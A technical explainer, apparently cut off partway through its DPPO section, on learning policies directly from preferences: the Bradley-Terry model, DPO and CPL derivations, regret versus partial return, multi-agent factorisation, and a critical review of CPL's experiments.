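# Learning Multi-Agent Policies Directly from Preferences: CPL, DPPO and DPO for Joint Actions

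## Preferences, policies and teams of agents

Preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons to train a machine to act. A judge, who may be a person or another program, looks at two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine to act more like the preferred behaviour. The usual method first fits a numerical reward function to the comparisons. Since 2023, several methods have skipped this step, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), contrastive preference learning (CPL) and direct preference-based policy optimisation (DPPO). They were designed for a single agent, meaning one machine or program that chooses actions. Work on teams of agents came later, and there is still little of it.

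Suppose two robots carry a table across a room, and a judge watches two recordings of them. In the first, the table stays level and reaches the far wall. In the second, one robot drops its end and the pair stop halfway. The judge prefers the first recording. The robots receive only this preference, with no score and no information about which robot dropped its end or when. Each robot runs its own controller and must update it using only that preference.

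### Terms for a single agent

At each time step, a single robot, or agent, is in a state $s$, which describes its situation, and takes an action $a$. Its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes those probabilities. A reward $r(s,a)$ is a number for how good the action was at that step. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that yields the most reward over time, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

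Reward covers one step only, and a robot that sets the table down to get a better grip loses a little now for a gain later. Two further quantities capture this. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same total if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. Their difference is the advantage:

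$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

If the robot can expect a total reward of 10 from where it stands, but only 8 once it has lurched to the left, lurching has an advantage of −2. The optimal advantage $A^*(s,a)$ is the same difference calculated for the best possible policy, so it measures how much worse an action is than the one that policy would choose in the same state.

A segment is a stretch of behaviour, $\sigma = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_k, a_k)$, and a preference pair is two segments with a label marking the one the judge prefers. Segments can be very short. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people clips of one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds on average to answer. They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

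### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from such answers, an algorithm needs a rule that connects them with numbers. Nearly all the work in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952. Give each segment a score $u$. The probability that the judge prefers segment 1 is then

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{u_1}}{e^{u_1} + e^{u_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_1 - u_2)}}.$$

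Suppose the level carry has a score of 3 and the dropped table a score of 2. The difference is 1, and the model predicts that the judge will choose the level carry with probability 0.73. A difference of 2 would raise this to 0.88, and equal scores would give 0.5. Scores of 103 and 102 give 0.73 again, because only the difference enters the formula. The absolute level of a score therefore cannot be determined from comparisons. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

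Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the recorded answers probable. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge chose the level carry and 1.31 if the judge chose the other. At a score difference of 10, the formula predicts about one wrong answer in 22,000. Tired human judges make mistakes more often than that, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a judge answers at random 10 per cent of the time.

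The model does not specify what the score consists of. Christiano and colleagues used the partial-return model, in which the score is the sum of the rewards in the segment. CPL is based on the regret model, which uses the sum of optimal advantages instead.

### Learning in two stages

The 2017 work set the pattern for what followed, with three processes running in parallel. In the first, the policy acts in its environment and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves it against the current reward estimate. In the second, the system picks pairs of clips from the resulting behaviour and shows them to a person, who chooses the better one. In the third, a neural network, the reward model, trains on all the answers so far and updates the reward estimate used in the first. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in eight simulated robotics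 tasks. With 900, it taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips in under an hour, although nobody had a reward function for a backflip.

Developers of language models usually run the stages one after the other. In the procedure that *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes, they first fit a reward model to people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward, with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, normally the model as it was before this stage.

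Critics of the two-stage method, most of whom proposed alternatives, object first that the second stage inherits the mistakes of the first. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, plotted a fitted model's predicted rewards for the hopping robot against the true ones and found that the model had missed much of the true rewards' structure. The policy is trained only on the fitted rewards, so its quality depends heavily on theirs. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same reason for seeking an alternative.

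Christiano and colleagues had already seen this in the video game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the rallies went on without end. As the policy improved, it reached situations that the early clips did not cover, where the reward model was unreliable. But this is evidence against relying on old comparisons at least as much as against reward models, since a direct method that trains once on a fixed set of pairs gets no new comparisons either.

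The other complaint is about the reinforcement learning itself. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) note in *Contrastive Preference Learning* that estimates of how to change the policy vary widely from sample to sample, and that methods that compute one value estimate from another can become unstable. For language models, Rafailov and colleagues add that reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, because it involves training several large networks and generating new answers throughout. The 2017 results suggest that these problems are real but often tolerable. Training on learned rewards was less steady than training on true ones, but average performance was about the same, and slightly better with 1,400 synthetic comparisons.

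Despite these drawbacks, a reward model has the considerable benefit that it can score behaviour nobody has compared. Christiano and colleagues obtained human feedback on less than 1 per cent of their agents' interactions with the environment, and used the reward model to score all of them. A reward model also helps when no new data can be collected. An and colleagues describe the common situation in which researchers have a small set of comparisons (between 100 and 500 in their own experiments) and a much larger store of unlabelled recordings. The usual approach is to fit a reward model to the small set and use it to label the large one.

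A policy trained by DPO can also rank new answers, since its probabilities imply a reward, but it tends to rank them less accurately than an explicit reward model does. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models on the same comparisons. The explicit reward model usually ranked unseen answers more accurately, especially when they had been paraphrased or translated. The researchers argue that the implied reward depends on the particular words of an answer, so raising it for one wording may not raise it for another with the same meaning. On mathematics and computer code, however, the implied reward did as well or better. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had concluded from models of two to seven billion parameters that the implied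 reward "consistently underperforms", which now looks too strong.

### From one agent to a team

For the two robots, the standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, sets it out in full. Its main parts, applied to the table, are these:

| Part | Symbol | In the example |
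|---|---|---|
| Agents | $i = 1, \dots, n$ | the two robots |
| State | $s$ | where the robots, the table and the walls are |
| Joint action | $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ | what both robots do at one time step |
| Transition | $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ | how the table moves when both act |
| Local observation | $o_i$ | what robot $i$'s own sensors register |
| Shared reward | $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ | one number for the pair |
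| Horizon | $H$ | the number of steps in the task |

The robots share a reward but have only local observations, so the problem is cooperative and decentralised. Since no robot sees the whole state, each does better by choosing its action based on its history $h_i$, which is what it has observed and done so far.

In the preference version, the agents never see the reward. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, keep a hidden reward in the model, and a judge who knows it compares two whole trajectories of the team. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, apply it to pairs of joint trajectories, in which every entry records the joint action and the score is for the whole team.

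A joint policy gives the probability of each joint action. In a Dec-POMDP it normally takes the factorised form, a product of one policy per agent:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i).$$

Given its own history, each robot chooses independently of the other's current choice. If the first robot lifts with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8, both therefore lift with probability 0.72. This independence rules out some forms of coordination.

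Robots that act independently need not be trained independently. Under centralised training with decentralised execution, engineers can train the robots with any information available in the laboratory or simulator, including the true state, both robots' sensor readings and each robot's policy. After training, each robot acts only on its own history. Amato notes that nobody seems to have defined the idea formally, and he applies the term to any training that uses information the agents will lack later. This information can include a judge's verdict on the whole team, since it is needed only during training.

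### How joint actions multiply

If five agents each have ten possible actions, the team has $10^5$, or 100,000, joint actions at each step. With segments one step long, a single state gives 45 different pairs of actions to compare for one agent, which a judge could go through in a few minutes, but about five billion pairs of joint actions for the team. Longer segments make both numbers far larger. Partial observation adds to the difficulty because a policy must then map whole histories to actions. Amato reports that the effort of solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP exactly grows doubly exponentially in the worst case.

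Factorisation is the usual way to keep the numbers manageable. Five separate policies need 50 probabilities in a given situation where an unrestricted joint policy needs 100,000. Value decomposition does the same for value functions: it builds the team's action value from one function per agent. The simplest scheme, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds them up,

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i),$$

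and a later one, QMIX, lets a neural network combine them in any way that never lowers the team's value when one agent's value rises. In both cases each agent can pick the action with its own highest value, and together the agents will have picked the joint action that the combined function rates best. The combined function may still be wrong about the team. A sum is exact only in extreme cases, such as agents whose tasks do not interact, and two robots under one table are hardly that. Nor is a single $Q_i$ the reward that agent can expect; it is only whatever number makes the total come out right.

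Bui and colleagues object that the older two-stage method needs a large set of comparisons to train a reward model that covers a team's many joint states and actions, and that any mismatch between the two stages then degrades the policies. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of using a learned reward model on pairs of language models that jointly summarise Reddit posts. One training algorithm, which relies on a learned estimate of the team's value, reached a quality score of 95.2 per cent with the true reward but only 23.9 with a reward model fitted to comparisons. A simpler algorithm without such an estimate fell only from 93.5 to 86.3, so the damage depends a good deal on how the second stage handles errors from the first. With the simpler algorithm, the two-stage method generally did better than a direct one across their tasks, though it remained sensitive to which comparisons the data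 contained.

The direct methods express a preference in terms of the policy's own probabilities. DPO scores an answer by how much training has raised its probability relative to the reference policy, and CPL scores a segment by the log probabilities the policy gives to the actions in it. With one robot, training makes the actions in the better recording more probable relative to those in the worse one. With two robots, the probability is that of a joint action, and training can raise it by changing either robot's policy, even that of a robot that held its end of the table level in both recordings. What, then, does a preference between two joint behaviours imply about each agent's policy?

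## How DPO and CPL replace the reward with the policy

It is easiest to work out what a preference implies about a policy when there is only one agent. In this setting, DPO and CPL both assume that a hidden reward lies behind the judge's choices. They derive a formula for the optimal policy under that reward, then invert it to express what the judge is scoring in terms of the policy's probabilities. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons then trains the policy itself. DPO assumes that the judge scores reward, while CPL assumes that the judge scores regret.

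### DPO: the reward as a log-ratio

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for language models, where the state is a prompt $x$ and the action is a complete answer $y$. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, start the derivation from the second stage of the older method, which looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

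The first term is the reward, and the second is the penalty for departing from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. On average, the penalty equals $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart.

The best policy under this objective has an exact formula:

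$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, and dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to 1. Substituting this formula into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. Only the divergence depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so no policy does better than $\pi^*$.

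Suppose there are two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy then gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for departing from the reference policy is smaller, and the better answer gets a probability of more than 0.999.

For a real language model nobody can compute $\pi^*$ like this, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 words. DPO gets round this by solving the formula for the reward:

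$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The reward is now $\beta$ times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so both carry the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels. In the example, the log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, and their difference of 1 is exactly the difference between the rewards. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$:

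$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \left[ \rho_\theta(y^+) - \rho_\theta(y^-) \right] \right), \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the log-ratio for answer $y$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. Since the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, training can reduce it while lowering the probability of both answers, provided the rejected one falls further.

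If the two answers came from different prompts, the term $\beta \log Z(x_1) - \beta \log Z(x_2)$ would remain, and it is as hard to compute as before. This matters for robots because two recordings seldom pass through the same states. Even if both start in the same state, their second actions usually start from different ones. Chance adds to the difficulty. As Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, a prompt and an answer fully determine the resulting text, but a robot can take the right action and still end up in a bad state.

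### Partial return and regret

CPL deals with differing states by assuming that the judge scores regret instead of partial return, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed.

Suppose a robot stands five steps from a door and receives a reward of −1 for every step until it gets there. In one two-step recording it walks towards the door and ends three steps away. In another it walks in the opposite direction and ends seven steps away. The rewards add up to −2 in both, so the partial-return model predicts that a judge will choose either with probability 0.5, although most people would choose the recording in which the robot gets closer. Hejna and colleagues describe a version in which only arriving at the goal earns a reward. Both sums are then 0, so the prediction is the same.

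Regret measures how much a segment lost against optimal play:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t).$$

If every action has only one possible outcome and there is no discounting, regret is the value of the first state minus the sum of the partial return and the value of the last state, because the values of the states in between cancel. For the robot, the value of a state is the negative of its distance from the door. Walking towards the door has a regret of $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$, and walking away has a regret of $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. Under the regret model, the judge prefers the first recording with probability 0.98.

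The two models agree in one special case, when outcomes are certain and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. A pair of complete answers to the same prompt meets these conditions, so the choice between the models makes no difference for DPO.

The partial return and regret models differ when luck affects the outcome. Someone who buys a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but regret still counts the purchase as a poor decision because it scores the decision rather than the result. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way and that training or interface design can influence which way they choose. The regret model also assumes that judges can recognise good play, which is less likely in tasks they know little about.

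Knox and colleagues preferred regret partly for mathematical reasons. They proved that an unlimited number of choices made according to the regret model determines which policies are optimal, and that choices made according to partial return may not. For example, raising the robot's reward from −1 to +1 per step doesn't change the difference in partial return between any two segments of equal length, so the predicted choices stay the same, but the best policy is now to stay away from the door forever. Partial return can also fail if the judge never makes a mistake, because the choices then show which segment has the higher return but not by how much. If segments are only one step long, choices made according to partial return contain no information about the discount factor.

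To find out which model describes people better, the researchers recruited subjects on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game. A van moves around a 10-by-10 grid, gaining 50 dollars if it reaches its destination and losing 50 if it hits a sheep. Each ordinary move costs a dollar or two depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short recordings. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

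On held-out answers, the average penalty was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial return model, compared with 0.69 for guessing 0.5 every time. The regret model did as well as one that always gave the chosen recording a probability of 0.57, and the partial return model did as well as one that always gave it 0.54. Regret therefore predicts people's answers better, but neither model predicts them well. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because subjects could also answer that two recordings were equally good, and no model can get below 0.69 on those answers.

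Other results from the same data support the finding. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people's choices still varied with the change in state value from start to end. Knox and colleagues also fitted reward functions to the answers. With fewer than about 100 answers, the reward functions that assumed regret led to near-optimal policies more often than those that assumed partial return. With larger sets, both led to near-optimal policies every time. The game suited the regret model in one respect, because the subjects knew the rules and rewards. But the researchers had deliberately made optimal play hard to work out, and had collected some of the comparisons solely to help the partial-return model.

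### Deriving CPL

Hejna and colleagues start from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness to the usual objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_t \gamma^t \left( r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \right) \right].$$

The constant $\alpha$ has the same role as $\beta$ in DPO. There is no reference policy, which amounts to having one that treats all actions alike. The best policy again has an exponential form, this time with the action value in place of the reward:

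$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{Q^*(s,b)/\alpha}}.$$

In this framework, $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the denominator is exactly the state value $V^*(s)$. The formula therefore simplifies to

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\alpha} = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

CPL can compare segments that pass through different states because the advantage already has $V^*(s)$ subtracted at every step, which leaves no normalising term to cancel. In DPO, the reward includes a normalising term that cancels only when two answers share a prompt.

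The advantage here differs slightly from the ordinary one. If two actions are equally good and all others are far worse, the best policy gives each of the two a probability of 0.5, so each has an advantage of $\alpha \log 0.5$, or about $-0.69\alpha$. Under the ordinary definition, both would have an advantage of 0. The difference shrinks as $\alpha$ decreases.

It remains to substitute $\alpha \log \pi$ for $A^*$ in the regret model. The score of a segment becomes the sum of the policy's own discounted log-probabilities, and the loss for one preference pair is

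$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} = -\log \frac{e^{S(\sigma^+)}}{e^{S(\sigma^+)} + e^{S(\sigma^-)}}, \qquad S(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Training uses no reward model or value function, and the robot does not need to act during it. The example here compares two two-step recordings that start in the same state and then diverge, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The table gives the policy's probability for each recorded action before and after some training, and the weighted logarithm that enters the score.

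| Action | Weight | Probability before | Weighted log | Probability after | Weighted log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, step 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Preferred, step 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.62 | 0.6 | −0.46 |
| Rejected, step 1 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.4 | −0.92 |
| Rejected, step 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.62 | 0.3 | −1.08 |

Before training, the preferred segment scores −2.23 and the rejected one −1.13, so the policy implies that the judge would make the recorded choice with probability 0.25, and the loss is 1.39. After training, the scores are −1.15 and −2.00, the probability is 0.70 and the loss is 0.36.

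Training changed all four probabilities, although the judge may have cared only about the first step. The loss contains no information about which steps mattered, and one comparison is not enough to work it out. Training raises the log-probability of every action in the preferred segment and lowers that of every action in the rejected segment, and it weights each change only by the discount and by how wrong the prediction was. Over many comparisons, an action that appears equally often in preferred and rejected segments is moved in both directions, so its probability tends to stay where it was.

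### What the theorems guarantee

Hejna and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that CPL recovers the optimal policy for the judge's hidden reward. The theorem assumes an unlimited number of preferences covering all possible segments, a judge who follows the regret model (including its random errors), and a policy network flexible enough to represent the answer. It also requires knowing the judge's discount factor, which Hejna and colleagues admit would be hard to communicate to a person.

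The proof uses the fact that, with unlimited data, the loss is lowest only when the policy's predicted preference probability equals the true one for every pair. The policy's scores can then differ from the true scores by at most a constant. That constant must be zero because action probabilities add up to 1 in every state under both the trained policy and the optimal one. A reward model has no such restriction, so comparisons do not determine its absolute level.

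Proposition 1 needs no assumption about the data. It states that for any policy CPL learns, the advantages $\alpha \log \pi$ are the optimal advantages for some reward function. Hejna and colleagues call this consistency. They contrast it with fitting an advantage function directly, where the fitted values may not be optimal advantages for any reward function. The proof uses the advantages themselves as the reward and shows that the policy is optimal for it. But the same argument works for any policy, including one with random weights before training. Consistency therefore ensures that the advantages correspond to some reward function, but it is no evidence that the policy matches the judge's preferences.

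### DPO as the one-step case

If the task ends after one action, there is no next state, and the optimal advantage is simply $r(s,a) - V^*(s)$. If both segments also start in the same state, $V^*(s)$ cancels between them and the regret model turns into the reward comparison that DPO uses. One difference remains, which is DPO's reference policy. Hejna and colleagues add it by replacing the randomness bonus with a KL penalty, after which

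$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

Substituting this gives the KL form of CPL, which scores a segment by the discounted sum of its log-ratios. When the segments have length one and share a starting state, the loss for this form is the DPO loss.

A language model's answer gets the same score whether it counts as one step or many. The model writes word by word, so the log-probability of the answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. If each word is a step and $\gamma = 1$, the KL form of CPL gives the same score as DPO.

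### Ties when data are finite

No real data set covers all possible segments, so many policies can fit the data equally well. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions. The data compare only the first two actions, and the judge chose each of them equally often. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the lowest possible loss. So does a policy with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the first two probabilities. This second policy takes the third action 80% of the time, even though the judge never evaluated it.

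The loss is convex in the log-probabilities but not strictly convex. Training therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one, but many policies can tie for the lowest loss. The set of tied policies is usually large, since there are far more combinations of state and action than comparisons. Adding a reference policy does not remove the ties. Its probabilities are fixed, so they shift the scores without favouring either of the tied policies, and DPO's loss would have the same ties in this example.

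To break the ties, Hejna and colleagues multiply the score of the rejected segment by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, a device they adapted from An and colleagues' DPPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}(\lambda)} = -\log \frac{e^{S(\sigma^+)}}{e^{S(\sigma^+)} + e^{\lambda S(\sigma^-)}}.$$

Raising both scores by the same amount doesn't change the ordinary loss. With $\lambda$ below 1, it reduces the loss, because the rise counts in full for the preferred segment and only in part for the rejected one. This favours policies that keep their probability on actions that occur in the data. In the three-action example, both policies have an ordinary loss of 0.69 per comparison. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the loss is 0.88 for the first policy, which stays with actions in the data, and 1.43 for the second. Hejna and colleagues prove more generally that if two comparisons have the same ordinary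 loss, the one whose segments are more probable under the policy has the lower loss when $\lambda$ is below 1.

Theorem 1 covers the loss without $\lambda$ but not the version with it, which did best in the experiments and which the researchers mainly report. The remedy also assumes that actions in the data are safer than actions outside it. This is reasonable for a robot that cannot try things out during training, but the remedy gives some credit even to actions that appear only in rejected segments.

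### The experiments of 2023

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does things like opening a drawer or pressing a button. They trained policies until the policies succeeded about half the time, recorded 2,500 attempts per task and cut out segments of 64 steps. A program supplied the preferences by estimating each segment's regret using another policy, which had been trained to succeed every time.

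There were two kinds of data set, dense and sparse. The dense kind had comparisons of every pair among 2,500 segments, about three million in all, which is more than human judges could make. The sparse kind had 20,000 segments but only 10,000 comparisons.

The main baseline was Preference IQL (P-IQL), which fits a reward model and then applies a reinforcement learning algorithm designed for fixed data sets. Simpler baselines imitated the preferred segments (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) or the attempts with the highest true reward. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did not consistently beat CPL even with 3.84 million additional training steps in the simulator.

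In the paper's main result, CPL beat the reinforcement learning baselines on five of the six tasks, but the paper is inconsistent about the conditions. The introduction reports this result for dense comparisons, while the results section reports it for sparse comparisons with direct readings of the simulator's state and says CPL did even better with dense ones. When policies worked from camera images, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on a fifth with dense comparisons, and the two were about level on most tasks with sparse ones. In a separate test on a fixed set of 5,000 segments, more comparisons per segment improved CPL's performance on every task except plate sliding.

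The savings in computation are clearer. Training from images on the same graphics card took 10.2 hours with CPL and 16.5 with P-IQL, hence the claim that CPL trains 1.6 times faster. CPL needed 2.1 million parameters and P-IQL 9.6 million, because P-IQL trains a reward model and two value functions in addition to the policy.

The preferences in these experiments came from estimated regret, so the experiments test CPL under its own assumption about judges. Hejna and colleagues argue that this also helped P-IQL, because a reward model fitted to such preferences approximates the optimal advantage, which makes the best action easy to identify. A smaller test on human preferences had mixed results. It used 100 or 500 human comparisons of simulated walking and hopping robots, and a separate preference predictor, as in DPPO, labelled the rest of the data. On one hopping data set, CPL scored 109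 and P-IQL 89. On one walking data set, CPL scored 48, against 72 for P-IQL and 77 for a two-stage method with a larger reward model. The researchers suspect that the walking preferences did not follow regret, because one person had produced them by applying rules fixed in advance. If so, the regret model does not describe this judge well, and judges who work from written rules are common.

### Later corrections

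Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) build on CPL in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*. They use the KL form, with a reference policy first trained to imitate the data, and add a label marking each segment as safe or unsafe. They then require the policy to make safe segments probable and unsafe ones improbable. In two simulated driving tasks with human feedback, 85 per cent of the resulting drives were safe. Ordinary CPL, trained on comparisons that asked people to weigh progress and safety together, reached 77 per cent and did slightly worse at completing the task. Each method had only three training runs with ten test drives each, so the gap may be partly noise. The safety labels still address a real limitation, since a single preference does not show whether progress or safety decided it.

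Cho and colleagues raise a more basic objection to CPL, which scores an action by $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ and so assumes optimal play after the action. They argue that the score should be $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^*(s)$, where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the recording, because a weak policy would waste a good position. In their example, an optimal policy does best by heading for a state worth 20, while a weaker policy does best by heading for a different state worth 10. If the data mix recordings from both policies without labelling which policy produced each one, the preferences appear contradictory when all play is assumed to be optimal, and the learner treats the contradiction as chance in the environment. They call this problem likelihood mismatch.

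Policy-labeled preference learning (PPL) records which policy produced each segment. The PPL paper proves that $Q^*(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ equals $\alpha$ times the discounted sum of KL divergences between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ over the states that follow. PPL subtracts this amount from CPL's score, approximating it over the next few steps of the recording. With no look-ahead, PPL is the same as CPL.

Whether CPL makes the mistake depends on how the judge evaluates actions. Knox and colleagues define regret with $Q^*$, so a judge who follows their model evaluates each action as if optimal play came next, regardless of who made the recording. For such a judge there is no mismatch. A mismatch arises if judges instead respond to what the recorded agent would probably have done next. Cho and colleagues' MetaWorld experiments cannot show which way people judge, because a program again supplied the preferences.

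Those experiments do cast doubt on the 2023 results. Cho and colleagues reused the recordings from CPL's own tests, and also built mixed data sets by combining attempts from policies that succeeded 20 and 50 per cent of the time. Averaged over the six tasks, the success rates in per cent were:

| Data | SFT | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, dense | 58 | 63 | 51 | 68 |
| Original, sparse | 55 | 69 | 51 | 72 |
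| Mixed, dense | 43 | 52 | 34 | 57 |
| Mixed, sparse | 44 | 58 | 40 | 66 |

On the original recordings, CPL beat P-IQL on one task of six with dense comparisons and on none with sparse ones. On average it did worse than SFT, which only imitates the preferred segments. Cho and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they warn that their preference labels may be noisier than the original ones because they skipped a step that made the regret estimates more accurate. But all four methods used the same labels, so CPL's advantage over two-stage learning seems at least to depend on accurate labels.

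The figures give less support to likelihood mismatch as the explanation. If mixing policies harmed CPL in particular, its success rate should have fallen further than the others when the data became mixed. With sparse comparisons, CPL, SFT and P-IQL each lost 11 points, while PPL lost about half as much. With dense comparisons, CPL lost 17 points, but SFT, which does not model regret, lost 16. A separate test gives more support to Cho and colleagues' account. When they replaced the true policy labels with a crude guess, PPL became only slightly worse on the original data but much worse on the mixed data, so knowing which policy produced a recording does seem to help.

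## How DPPO trains a policy from predicted preferences

DPO and CPL train only on comparisons that a judge has made. In DPPO, An and colleagues first train a network to predict the judge's choices. They then use it to compare segments that no judge has seen, and train the policy on the predicted choices. This lets them also train on the large store of unlabelled recordings.

DPPO also has a looser theoretical basis than DPO and CPL, which start from a hidden reward and a formula for the optimal policy. DPPO assumes that a good policy acts more like the preferred segment than the rejected one, and no theorem links the result to an optimal policy.

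### The preference predictor

The predictor takes two segments and gives a probability $\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)$ that the judge would prefer the first. It is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. It computes a list of numbers for each step of a segment, pools these lists, and passes the result through a final layer that produces a preference score. Its loss has two parts:

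$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\left[\log \hat P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-)\right] + \nu\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}\left[\left(\hat P(\sigma \succ \sigma') - 0.5\right)^2\right].$$

The first part is the usual penalty for mispredicting a recorded answer. The second part, the smoothness regulariser, needs no answers. It takes a segment $\sigma$ from the unlabelled store and a second segment $\sigma'$ that starts slightly earlier or later in the same recording, and penalises any prediction other than 0.5. Segments were 100 steps long and the shift had a standard deviation of 20 steps, so about two thirds of these pairs shared at least 80 steps. With $\nu = 1$, as in the experiments, a prediction of 0.9 for such a pair adds a penalty of 0.16. Without this term, predictions varied widely between segments that a person could hardly tell apart.

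After training the predictor, DPPO draws pairs of segments from the unlabelled store and marks as preferred whichever segment has a predicted probability above 0.5, so a prediction of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99. (The paper prints this rule with the labels reversed, but the rest of the text makes the intention clear.) An and colleagues ignored the predictor's confidence because their results were already good without it, and they list as a limitation that the method does not model label noise.

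### From distances to a loss

To train the policy, DPPO measures how far its actions are from those in a segment:

$$d(\pi, \sigma) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{t=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)} \left\| \tilde a - a_t \right\|.$$

Actions here are lists of numbers, such as motor commands. The formula computes the straight-line distance between the policy's action and the recorded one at each recorded state, then averages these distances over the steps. An and colleagues used policies that always choose the same action in a given state, so the expectation is unnecessary.

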